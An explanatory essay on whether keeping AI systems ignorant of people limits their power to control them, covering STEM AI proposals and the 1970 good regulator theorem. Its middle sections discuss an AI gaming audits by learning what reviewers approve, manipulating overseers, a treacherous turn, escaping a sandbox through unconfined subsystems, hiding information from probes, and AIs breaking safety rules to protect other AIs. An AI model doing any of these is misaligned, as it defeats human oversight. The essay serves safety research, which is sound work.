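# Does limiting what an AI models about people limit its power to control them?

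## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of its research tries to give a system more knowledge of people: what they want, what they approve of, and how they would judge a plan. A less common proposal is to keep an AI from representing people, or some parts of their lives, so that it can still do useful work in engineering or mathematics but lacks the knowledge it needs to deceive or manipulate anyone. The hope is that an AI cannot control what it cannot model. A 1970 theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, appears to support this hope, since it is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

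### The argument

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Controlling people requires a model of them.
2. A design can withhold that model from an AI.
3. So the design limits the AI's control over people.

Controlling people means making what they do, what they believe or what happens to them fall within a range the controller has set. Control doesn't require bad intentions, so a lifeguard who clears a beach before a storm controls the swimmers.

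The argument depends mostly on the word "requires". If the first premise were only that a model of people *helps* in controlling them, hardly anyone would deny it. But it would then follow only that an AI without the model will control people less well, or with more effort, than the same AI with the model. The difference could be large or small, and the AI without the model might still succeed.

Some advocates of designs that limit what an AI models about people claim only that such models help an AI control them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, which sets out the design proposal, describes manipulation and concealment as "much easier" for a system with a good psychological model of humans. The claim that a model is necessary comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), who wrote in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that their theorem changes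 the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". If that holds for the control of people, the first premise is strong enough for the argument.

The weaker claim, that modeling people helps an AI control them, is still useful. If lacking such a model made manipulation a thousand times harder, a designer would want that protection. But the designer would have to estimate the added difficulty separately for each way the AI might affect people, and consider whether a capable enough system could overcome it. The stronger claim, that an AI must model people to control them, would make those estimates unnecessary, but a single controller that keeps people within a set range without modeling them is enough to refute it. Its defender would then have to fall back on a narrower claim, such as that persuasion requires a model, or on the claim that models help.

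### Regulation, entropy and information

A *regulator* is whatever chooses actions so that outcomes stay within a desired range despite disturbances. An *outcome* is what finally happens, and a *disturbance* is anything that tends to push the outcome out of that range. Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The disturbances include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's own posture. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a shot that hits the bird.

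In a simpler case, one person tosses a fair coin onto a table. A second person, the regulator, wants it to show heads and may turn it over or leave it alone. The toss is the disturbance, and the final face is the outcome. The regulator can get heads every time if she sees the coin, but only half the time if she is blindfolded, whatever she does.

*Entropy* puts a number on the difference. It measures, in bits, how uncertain or spread out an outcome is. For an outcome whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, the formula is

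$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero, and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. *Prediction in Projection* (2018) treats entropy as a count of yes-or-no questions. Learning how a fair coin fell takes one question, and a coin that always lands heads needs none. In the game, the regulator who can see reduces the entropy of the outcome from one bit to zero, while the blindfolded regulator leaves it at one.

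Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. This measures only how steady the outcomes are. A regulator who left the coin showing tails every time would also achieve zero entropy, even if the goal was heads.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call carries one bit about the toss. If the friend is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin fell, the call carries about 0.53 bits, because 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If the friend is guessing, it carries zero bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either one (Pinkard and Waller, 2022, *A visual introduction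 to information theory*).

The same quantity can describe a regulator's actions. When the regulator sees the coin, her actions share one bit of information with the toss, so anyone who watched only her actions could work out how the coin had fallen. They share no information with the toss when she wears the blindfold.

Suppose the blindfolded regulator can also swap the coin for a two-headed one. She then gets heads every time, though her actions still carry no information about the toss. An *override action* is one that, like this swap, produces the same outcome whatever state the controlled system is in. With this action available, she no longer needs to know how the coin fell, though she does need to know that the substitute has two heads, which is knowledge about her tools and not about the toss. Whether a task requires knowledge of the controlled system therefore depends partly on which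 actions are available, so a claim that control requires a model rests on an assumption about those actions, whether or not it is stated.

### What counts as a model

The word "model" has at least two senses in this literature, and the argument can shift from one to the other. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *being* a model from *having* one, using phrases taken from Seth and Tsakiris.

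A system *is* a model of another when it behaves as a mapped, possibly simplified, copy of it. The regulator who sees the coin is a model of the toss because she leaves the coin for heads and turns it for tails, so each of her actions corresponds to one outcome. Conant and Ashby's theorem uses "model" in this sense, with the regulator's actions being "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". A system *has* a model of another when it has internal states that carry information about the other system and change with evidence about it.

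A traffic light can match the pattern of traffic without having a model of it. A light on a fixed timer, with longer green phases during commuting hours, behaves like a rough copy of the commuters' day, but it would do the same if they all stayed at home. A light with sensors in the road has a model of the traffic, because it keeps a running estimate of the queue and revises it as cars arrive.

Reference works do not always distinguish between being a model and having one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, for example, states the theorem using the phrase "must be (contain) a model". The distinction matters a great deal to the argument about AI, because a designer who keeps an AI ignorant of people removes a model that the AI would otherwise *have*. A proof that a successful controller must *be* a model would not, without some further step, show that ignorance disables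 it. The argument works only if "model" means the same thing in both premises.

There is also some disagreement over how to tell whether a system has a model at all. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a neural network contains a model of the world when some simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified picture of the world off the network's internal activity. They argue that good performance is not enough, because a program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and little is gained by saying that such a program has a model of the game.

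Virgo and colleagues argue that an observer can attribute a model to anything that regulates successfully, but that the model may be *trivial*, meaning that the system's internal state carries no changing information about what is modelled. For example, an observer could attribute to a locked door at most a trivial model of the people in the street.

The argument has a problem whether or not trivial models count. If they do, the first premise is easy to defend, but the second fails, because a door has such a model simply by being a door, and no designer can withhold it. If they don't, the designer can withhold a nontrivial model, but whether control requires one is an open question.

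In this report, a *human model* is any learned or built-in representation of how people think, choose or respond. An *individual model* represents one particular person, and a *population model* represents how people respond on average. A supermarket that puts sweets beside the till relies on a population model. It cannot predict whether the next customer will buy them, but it does not need to if it wants to control the week's sales. Denying an AI access to all personal files may still leave it with an excellent population model.

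### What a design can limit

The second premise covers three different kinds of limit: on the *data* an AI receives about people, on the *representations* it forms of them, and on the *uses* it makes of those representations.

Limits on data restrict the information an AI system receives. A developer might leave certain subjects out of the training text, train the system in an artificial world with no human writing, or deny a finished system access to its users' records.

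Limits on representations apply to what the system makes of its input, which is harder to predict. Li and colleagues' standard example is a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The network was not trained to track sentiment, but the activity of one of its units closely followed the sentiment of the review, and the paper treats that unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. A system can evidently form a representation of people while learning a different task. Li and colleagues also describe the opposite situation, in which the data contain the model before any learning starts. Counts of which words appear near each other already hold a rough map of social and geographical relations. This seems to imply that an AI with no human model in its own network might still be able to use one if it can consult material that contains it.

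Limiting how a system uses its model of a person does not remove the model. For example, a medical system might model a patient's fear so that it can explain a diagnosis gently, while a rule forbids it to exploit that fear to sell a treatment. The rule may be a good one, but the argument in premises does not support it, because the system still has the model. The patient's protection depends on whatever enforces the rule.

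### Four kinds of control

Controllers also use different means. *Persuasion* changes what people believe or want by communicating with them. *Incentives* change the rewards or penalties attached to people's options but leave the choice to them. *Constraint* takes options away. *Force* acts directly on people's bodies or property, whatever they choose.

Some ways of controlling people depend on knowledge of them, and others don't. A locked door can keep a whole town out of a shop at night without any information about the people outside. A skilled salesman listens to the customer, guesses at a budget, and changes course when he notices boredom. Without any knowledge of his customers, he can only read from a script. He may still sell something that way, particularly if the script's writer understood how buyers behave on average, but he has lost most of his skill.

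The comparison with a lock is imperfect. The locksmith knew something about people, at least the size of their hands and the tools they carry, and an AI that had to invent its own locks might need to know as much. But this knowledge is more about bodies than minds, so an AI whose designer had removed only psychology would still have it. People also adapt. A burglar who finds the door locked tries the window, and keeping him out for long may take a guard who can think like him. Locks also can't produce some outcomes, such as making a customer believe that a shop's prices are fair.

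Incentives depend on knowledge of people more than a locked door does, but less than a salesman does. A parking fine works on strangers if most of them dislike losing money, and that assumption is a simple model of the population. The first premise, that control requires a model of people, may therefore be true of some kinds of control and false of others. If so, withholding human models from an AI would protect people against some uses of power but not others.

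Nine cases test the argument, with the same three questions for each: what the controller had to know, what it could do without knowing, and whether withholding a model would have weakened it. The first case is the design proposal. The second is the 1970 theorem and the third is a group of later theorems, and both concern what sort of model the mathematics requires. The fourth is thermostats and other simple devices and the fifth is the theory of information in control, and both concern how little a regulator needs. The sixth, a result in game theory, raises the question of whether one player can dictate terms to another without representing the other's mind. The seventh is states that governed through crude records of their people, and the question is what they lost because the records were crude. The eighth is experiments on persuasion by language models, and the question is whether facts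 about the listener make a message more effective. The ninth is attempts to remove a subject from an AI's training data, which test the second premise directly because they show whether developers can withhold a model.

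## The proposal to build AI without models of people

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Thoughts on Human Models* in early 2019. Safety researchers were mostly planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and mostly expected it to learn from people. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more work on systems that don't. They gave reasons to be cautious about human models but said the reasons were not meant to be decisive.

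### The reasons for leaving people out

The proposal's longest argument is about audits. It starts from the premise that procedures for finding out what people want, such as asking whether they approve, can miss what they want on reflection. A human model captures the procedures, so it can predict very accurately what people will approve of and still be wrong about what is good for them.

Suppose engineers use an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They aren't sure the AGI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data about an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see how it handles unfamiliar input. The designs, supporting arguments and measurements all look reasonable. Should the engineers now run it on the real city and build what it proposes?

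Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far engineers can trust a design that looks good to them depends heavily on whether the AGI that produced it modelled people. If it didn't, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it did, it may have found a design that suits the engineers' judgement, which is also what they use to check the design. The AGI's outputs then share more mutual information with the audit, so the audit is less independent. The essay compares this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that a higher mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

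Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of an AGI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 66% chance of being good. If the AGI learns what reviewers like, so that they approve its bad designs as often as its good ones, that chance falls to 30%, the same as without any review.

The argument is about how much engineers can learn from an audit, not how good the designs are. An AGI that understood passengers might well design better transit. If 70% of its designs were good, the city would do slightly better with one of them, even after a worthless audit, than with an approved design from the AGI that knew nothing about people. But the engineers couldn't tell whether this was the case, because they had meant to find out from the audit.

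Leaving out human models doesn't remove the bias completely. If the engineers reject a strange design, adjust the AGI and try again, they are selecting for designs that pass their review, even if the AGI doesn't model them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only once per round of debugging, whereas an AGI that models its reviewers can search for designs they will approve the whole time it is working.

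Kumar and Garrabrant next argue that programmers make mistakes. Even a team with a perfect theory of safe AI could implement it badly and build a slightly different system from the one it intended. They want all such systems to be safe too. A faulty system's behaviour still depends on the information it has, so they would prefer it to have little information about human preferences. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign, which would make a system meant to solve puzzles avoid solving them, but would make a system meant to satisfy people's preferences work to frustrate them.

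An accident with the puzzle-solver would therefore be less bad, but still dangerous. A system that pursued puzzles without limit might take over land and power stations to run more computers. It would then determine what happened to people without modeling them at all.

Manipulation is one of these possible accidents. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes its overseers will make needs only a small change to start exploiting those mistakes, while a system without a model of people would have to acquire one first. Kumar and Garrabrant don't say that a system without human models would be unable to break into a computer or hide what it was doing.

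A related danger is blackmail by outsiders. If an AI cares about people's welfare and knows in detail what that consists of, someone can threaten to harm people unless the AI does what they want. A blackmailer has much less leverage over an AI that cares only about theorems.

The last two reasons depend on the possibility that a detailed model of a person would itself be something like a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of morally significant beings inside a computation. An accurate enough simulation of someone in pain might be in pain. Human models might also produce unexpected agents, because people pursue goals, and a system that has to predict them may develop a component that pursues goals too. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely. Mind crime would be a reason to avoid modelling people even if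 a model gave an AI no power over anyone.

### The difficulties they concede

The essay gives almost as much attention to why the proposal is hard. One problem is making such a system useful. A system that knows nothing about people might be superb at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, but somebody would still have to use those abilities to create a better future, and giving them to everyone, or to a few people, wouldn't obviously do that.

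A closely related problem is that people who specify a goal for a machine nearly always leave out something they care about. If engineers tell a system to minimise the average journey time in a city, it may cut off a suburb where few people live. Many researchers respond by having the machine infer what its users mean, but nobody knows how to automate that without a model of the users. Avoiding models of people may also limit performance, since the best way to do some tasks may be to copy aspects of human thinking, and information about what people want may be hard to separate from those aspects.

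The most important difficulty for the argument about control is what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. Tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people still contain information about them. A transit system is for passengers, so even a description of the problem gives the machine some information about them. A set of abstract puzzles contains information about whoever designed it. The physical world contains such information too, since an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been careful to walk round it. So even if a designer removed every book and conversation from an AI's training data, a capable learner could still infer a good deal about people from what remained. Kumar and Garrabrant leave open the empirical question of how much it could infer, and how fast.

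Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all. They suggest steering research towards systems that are less likely to learn models of people by default, such as an AI trained in a computer-generated world instead of on human text and video. They also want safety methods that would work for such systems, including ways to measure side effects and to contain an AI securely.

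### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, made the idea more concrete in May 2020, in an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. One proposal, "STEM AI", was to train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that it never reasons about anything outside those problems. Hubinger thought such a system would be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

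Hubinger didn't think this restriction made the AI safe. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so if training went far enough, the system that scored best on STEM problems would probably have aims that conflicted with people's. The hope was that a system confined to its subject would never act on those aims. But Hubinger argued that a system that considers only things inside its sandbox could still build another system that considers things outside it. For instance, an AI that writes software to solve an engineering problem might write a learning program that isn't confined to that subject.

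Hubinger expected that STEM AI's progress on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI would produce. But it was the only one of his eleven proposals that couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human aims, because that research is partly about people and STEM AI's safety depends on not modeling them. It might therefore give the world powerful technology, including the means to build more dangerous AI, without any better understanding of how to control it.

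### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who was sceptical of the proposal. By then Garrabrant had a new main reason for it, which he said was missing from the 2019 essay. He still held that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but he now meant that an overseer would find it hard to tell the two apart. He was less concerned that a system might suddenly slide from modelling into manipulation.

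If an overseer who can partly read what is going on inside an AI finds a representation of somebody's beliefs in one that works on physics, something has gone wrong, and the overseer can stop it. But an AI tutor needs to represent what the student believes in order to explain anything, and it could use the same representation to flatter the student into buying another month of lessons. The overseer can't tell which it is doing just by finding the representation. Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious work might let people distinguish a superintelligent system's reasoning about physics from its reasoning about people, but he had no hope that they would learn to distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning.

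On this view, the rule "no human models" is useful mainly because an overseer has a chance of checking whether an AI follows it, though it also forbids a lot of harmless thinking. The rule would keep this advantage even if an AI could do plenty of damage without modelling anyone. But its value depends on transparency tools that could find a human model if the AI had one.

Shah replied that the extent to which an AI models people, which he proposed rating from 0 to 10, depends mainly on its task and much less on who supplies the feedback during training. The example discussed was iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme devised by the researcher Paul Christiano in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI assistants. Shah thought this scheme could produce an AI that was excellent at physics but knew little about people.

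Garrabrant objected that the human experts in such a scheme mark answers right or wrong and also judge how the system reached them, and those judgements contain a lot of information about how people think. Shah agreed and said his original claim had been too strong. He suggested that feedback on the process might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he admitted to making up. In a system for sales or marketing it might add 1%, because the task already requires so much of that information.

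He did not accept that developers should therefore give up such feedback. If people don't guide how a system reasons, it has to discover how to reason through something like a vast evolutionary search. That search may produce methods that nobody understands, so avoiding the risk of manipulation could create another. Garrabrant agreed that there were two dangers and said he wasn't sure which was larger. He wanted people to investigate both approaches because he was satisfied with neither.

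Garrabrant and Shah both thought that systems which model people are harder to oversee, that some tasks require far more of this modelling than others, and that relying on AI without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant still wanted to pursue the approach, because he expected most plans to fail and few people were working on this one. Shah thought human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, but he favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

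Shah also said that the protection might fail for far more capable systems. He said the best argument for STEM AI is that an AI needs a model of its overseers to carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to act against them. He mostly believed this for systems somewhat more capable than people. But he thought a far more capable system would probably seek resources, study the outside world to get them, and discover people there. It could then learn about them quickly and carry out the treacherous turn. Garrabrant didn't dispute this and said that nobody should rely on such systems forever.

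Shah is a sceptic, but his reconstruction of the other side's argument includes the strong premise that one way of overpowering people requires a model of them. He doubts that the AI would stay ignorant of people for long, which counts more against the claim that a designer can withhold the model than against the claim that the AI needs one.

An audience member raised a problem for both claims. An AI might reason about agents in general, as game theorists do, without knowing that humans exist, and might still try to attack whoever was running it. Garrabrant found this less frightening than an AI with human models, but still frightening. He and Shah agreed that a designer taking this approach should probably exclude all reasoning about agents. That would exclude much more than psychology, and Garrabrant worried that powerful problem-solving of any kind might require reasoning about agents.

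### Hiding information about people

In June 2021, Christiano considered a narrower use of the same idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He was trying to train an AI to answer questions honestly. If people grade the answers, the AI can do well either by saying what it believes or by giving the answers it predicts the graders would give. He called the second strategy the instrumental policy. It is dangerous because the two strategies give different answers exactly when the graders are wrong. If the AI knew very little about people, it would have difficulty predicting them, and answering honestly might be easier to learn.

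Christiano found that withholding information about people from an AI would block only one of two routes to the instrumental policy. In the first, the AI already has a model of people and reuses it to answer questions. An AI with no information about people couldn't do this, but he thought some information would inevitably leak, because human artifacts reveal how their makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. In the second, the AI learns to translate from its own picture of the world into the graders' picture. Withholding information doesn't block this route, because the AI can work out how the graders see things from the graded questions and answers alone.

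Christiano's more general objection was that the approach amounts to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. Here the secret is a fixed set of facts about people, and the system that mustn't discover them keeps getting more capable. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training. He said he might return to hiding information if everything else failed, but that he was not "nearly that desperate yet".

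Commenters on his post discussed whether anyone could verify that an AI lacked a human model. An obvious test is to train a second AI, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first one's internal states, and to train the first one until the adversary fails. But if the adversary already contains those facts, its success doesn't show that the first AI contains them too. If the fact were the result of a coin toss, the experimenter could toss the coin again and see whether the first AI's internal states changed with the result, but nobody can rerun the training in a world where human psychology is different. Training the adversary with questions about people may teach it the facts themselves instead of how to extract them from the first AI. If the adversary has little time or computing power, the first AI may be able to hide information from it.

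Garrabrant had run into the same problem with his own rule. He had talked about looking for mutual information between people and the AI's internal states, but he thought this was impractical to compute and that the concept he really needed did not exist yet. This is a serious weakness because he now defended the proposal mostly on the ground that an overseer could check it.

### What developers built instead

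The companies that later built the leading general systems did the opposite. Their models first learn to predict how human writing continues, and that writing contains a lot about what people believe, want and fall for. Developers have tried removing particular subjects from the text, but they have generally used as much of it as possible.

*AI Safety* (2026) raises the related worry that systems trained to continue human text may pick up human drives as well as human knowledge. It suggests that this could explain some misbehaviour that serves no goal the user has set, such as an AI breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

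Some strong scientific systems have learned without human writing. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, January 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system trained on human and mouse genomes. It takes a stretch of a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of measurements of how cells use it, such as how strongly they express a gene. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the living world, works much like a language model but predicts the next letter of a genome instead of the next word. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters, and *From rules to foundation models* puts its training data at about 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 100,000 genomes. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers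 designed new working genes with earlier Evo models, trained on the DNA of bacteria and other simple organisms, by giving the model a stretch of genome and letting it continue.

These systems are the closest anyone has come to building STEM AI, and they support a modest version of Hubinger's hope, that AI can sometimes do valuable science without being trained on text. But each covers a single field, and one that models genes could not design an engine. Shah had expected roughly this. In 2021 he cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof that the approach sometimes works, but said he would bet against it for scientific reasoning in general, because learning from people how to reason is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

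AlphaGenome's training data came partly from human bodies. But a genome contains very little information about how a person thinks or chooses, so a system like this has no obvious way to persuade anyone.

The largest current attempt to build AI without human data is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, sums up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to learn from its own actions in a world built to teach it. This is close to the virtual world that Kumar and Garrabrant recommended in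 2019, but the company chose it because it expects such a system to go beyond human knowledge, not for safety. The company also doesn't seem to want a system that stays ignorant of other minds, since the investors' list of inventions that the system might rediscover begins with language, which would be of little use without others to talk to.

Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is the current safety proposal closest in spirit to STEM AI, but it aims to leave out preferences about the world rather than knowledge of people. It centres on a system that only predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes how this system would learn to estimate the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training depends only on a fixed body of data and the system's initial assumptions, so the consequences of its predictions cannot reward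 or change it. It would probably still know a great deal about people, because it learns from statements in their language. If the design works, it would also address part of the worry about audits, since the predictor would gain nothing from an auditor's approval.

The idea that an AI is safer if it knows less about people survives in the testing of finished systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains how a developer could argue that a model is unable to manipulate its overseers. One way is to show that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires, and the paper lists theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, as "essential". A developer could therefore present poor results on tests of theory of mind as evidence of safety. Kumar and Garrabrant never claimed that such an ability was necessary, and their essay doesn't mention the 1970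 theorem. The 2025 paper's claim covers only manipulation, and an AI that failed every test of theory of mind could still control people physically, for example by locking a door.

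## The good regulator theorem of 1970

The mathematical support for the claim that a controller must have a model comes from a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Kumar and Garrabrant never made this claim. Engineers were already modelling air traffic, the movement of money between banks and the hormones of pregnant sheep in the hope that a model would help, but a sponsor could always object that some other method would work better. A proof that good regulation requires a model would answer that objection. It would also give brain scientists a reason to look for a model in the brain, since a brain regulates its owner's survival.

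The proof is valid and takes about a page, but it establishes much less than the paper's title implies because of what Conant and Ashby mean by "good regulator", "model" and "simplicity".

### The setup

The theorem concerns three sets of events. S contains the events in the system that someone wants to regulate, R contains the events in the regulator, and Z contains the outcomes. At an airport, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. R is what happens in the control tower, and Z is everything that can happen at the airport, good or bad. A fixed table, which Conant and Ashby call ψ, gives the outcome for every combination of a system event and a regulator event:

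$$Z = \psi(R, S).$$

This step is deterministic. Chance enters earlier, because each state of the system has a fixed probability, and it can also enter through the regulator. The conditional probabilities $p(R \mid S)$ give the chance that the regulator takes each action in each state. They are all ones and zeros if the regulator follows a strict rule, but some are fractions if it chooses some actions at random.

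The paper starts with an intuitive standard: a good regulator keeps every outcome within a set of good outcomes, G. For numerical outcomes, Conant and Ashby mention a second standard, how far the outcomes typically stray from zero. They then adopt a third, minimal entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z)$, for the rest of the paper, and the proof doesn't use G. They chose entropy because it also works when people can sort outcomes into kinds but can't measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

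Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulator. An error-controlled regulator responds after the outcome has started to go wrong, while a cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself. A cow regulates its temperature in both ways. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby regard error control as inferior because it needs some error to work on and so can't bring the entropy of the outcomes to zero. They concentrate on cause control but hold that the theorem applies to both.

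### The theorem, with an example

An *optimal* regulator is one that makes $H(Z)$ as small as the table and the probabilities of S allow. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's events are a function $h$ of the system's events:

$$R = h(S).$$

Anyone who knew the state of the system and the function could therefore say exactly what the regulator would do. "Simplest" here means only that the regulator never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because this function exists.

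Imagine a dial with three positions, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle. Chance sets the dial to one of them, each with probability 1/3, and this starting position is S. The regulator then turns the dial forward by R clicks, where R is 0, 1 or 2. The final position is $Z = (R + S) \bmod 3$, which means that the count goes back to 0 after 2. The table ψ looks like this:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
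| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that sees the dial can leave it alone at 0, turn it two clicks from 1, and turn it one click from 2. The dial then always ends at 0, so the entropy of the outcome is 0 bits. A regulator that always turns the dial by the same amount leaves all three final positions equally likely, and the entropy is

$$H(Z) = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}.$$

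Choosing the number of clicks at random wouldn't help a regulator that can't see the dial. Whatever it does, the final position is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2.

### The proof

The main step is a lemma that an optimal regulator may use several actions in the same state only if they all lead to the same outcome.

Suppose that they don't. In some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes takes another that leads to $z_2$. Overall, counting every state, these outcomes have probabilities $a$ and $b$, and we can label them so that $a$ is at least as large as $b$. Now change the regulator slightly, so that in this state it takes the first action a little more often and the second a little less. This moves a small amount of probability, Δ, from $z_2$ to $z_1$ and leaves everything else alone. The entropy changes at the rate

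$$\frac{dH}{d\Delta} = \log_2 \frac{b - \Delta}{a + \Delta},$$

which is negative for any positive Δ, because the number on top is smaller than the number underneath. The new regulator therefore has lower entropy than the old one. But the old one was supposed to be optimal, so this is a contradiction, and the lemma follows.

The dial illustrates the lemma. Suppose a regulator turns the dial correctly from positions 1 and 2, but from 0 it leaves the dial alone only three times in four and otherwise turns it one click. The dial ends at 0 with probability 11/12 and at 1 with probability 1/12, an entropy of about 0.41 bits. The regulator can reduce the entropy to zero by always leaving the dial alone at 0.

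The second step removes any remaining randomness. By the lemma, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. In each state, we can therefore give one of these actions probability 1 and the others probability 0 without changing the outcome. The regulator now has a single action for each state, and this assignment of actions to states is the function $h$, which completes the proof.

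Conant and Ashby assume, for simplicity, that every optimal regulator produces the same probabilities for the outcomes. The dial violates this assumption, because one rule always brings it to 0, another always to 1 and a third always to 2, all with zero entropy. The argument still holds, because it applies to each optimal regulator separately. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an essay that extends the 1970 result, drops the assumption.

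### An action that works in every state

Now give the regulator an override action, a reset button that returns the dial to 0 from any position. This adds one row to the table:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that always presses the button brings the entropy to zero, so it is optimal. It never acts at random, so it also counts as simplest. The theorem therefore applies, and the regulator's action is a function of the dial's position, as the theorem implies. But that function has the value "reset" for every position, so the action shares no information with the starting position, just as swapping in the two-headed coin shared none with the toss. The regulator is still a model of the dial by Conant and Ashby's definition.

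With four actions and three positions there are 64 possible rules, and ten of them give an outcome with zero entropy. Eight always bring the dial to 0, through different combinations of button presses and clicks, one always brings it to 1 and one always brings it to 2. Under the theorem, all ten count as equally simple because none of them chooses actions at random. Most people would say the simplest is to press the button every time, which is the only one of the ten that works without looking at the dial. So choosing the simplest regulator, in the everyday sense, would mean choosing the one that uses no information about the system.

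A locked shop door works on people in much the same way, since it keeps them out whatever they are thinking.

### The criticisms

The theorem has a mixed reputation, even among people who like the idea behind it. Ruffini (2025) records the usual complaints in *The Algorithmic Regulator*: the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose, and the proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in the 1970 paper's title.

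One complaint is that the word "every" in the paper's title is wrong, because the theorem covers only some good regulators. Virgo and colleagues make this point and note that the mathematician John Baez had made it in a 2016 blog post and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth in another in 2021. In their comments on the proof, Conant and Ashby themselves accept that some optimal regulators are not models, and add that these are "all unnecessarily complex". The flaw seems fairly minor, since anyone with an optimal regulator that makes random choices can replace it with one that doesn't and get exactly the same outcomes. The accurate claim is that at least one optimal regulator always follows a fixed rule.

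The definition of "model" is a much bigger problem. Conant and Ashby saw that the word was hard to pin down. They start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and move on to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They find no natural point at which models stop and other things begin. They even remark that one could seemingly make "practically any assertion one likes" come true by adjusting the definitions, but they think they have found one case that deserves to be stated. In that case the system and the regulator respond to the same input $i$, the system with $\sigma(i)$ and the regulator with $\rho(i)$. The regulator is a model if some function $h$ satisfies

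$$\rho(i) = h(\sigma(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

Conant and Ashby call this a type of isomorphism. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a critique from an online forum, objects that an isomorphism normally preserves structure perfectly, so that one can recover the original from the copy. The 1970 definition doesn't guarantee this. Under it, a constant function is "isomorphic" to anything, much as a sheet of paper with one dot on it could pass for a map of any country.

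According to the same critique, the theorem doesn't show that a regulator has to use the state of the system to work out its action, or that an observer could always recover the state from the action. Both claims are false when the outcome doesn't depend on the state. The critique concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial, and that the paper is wrong to make the more interesting claim that the best action requires a model of the system.

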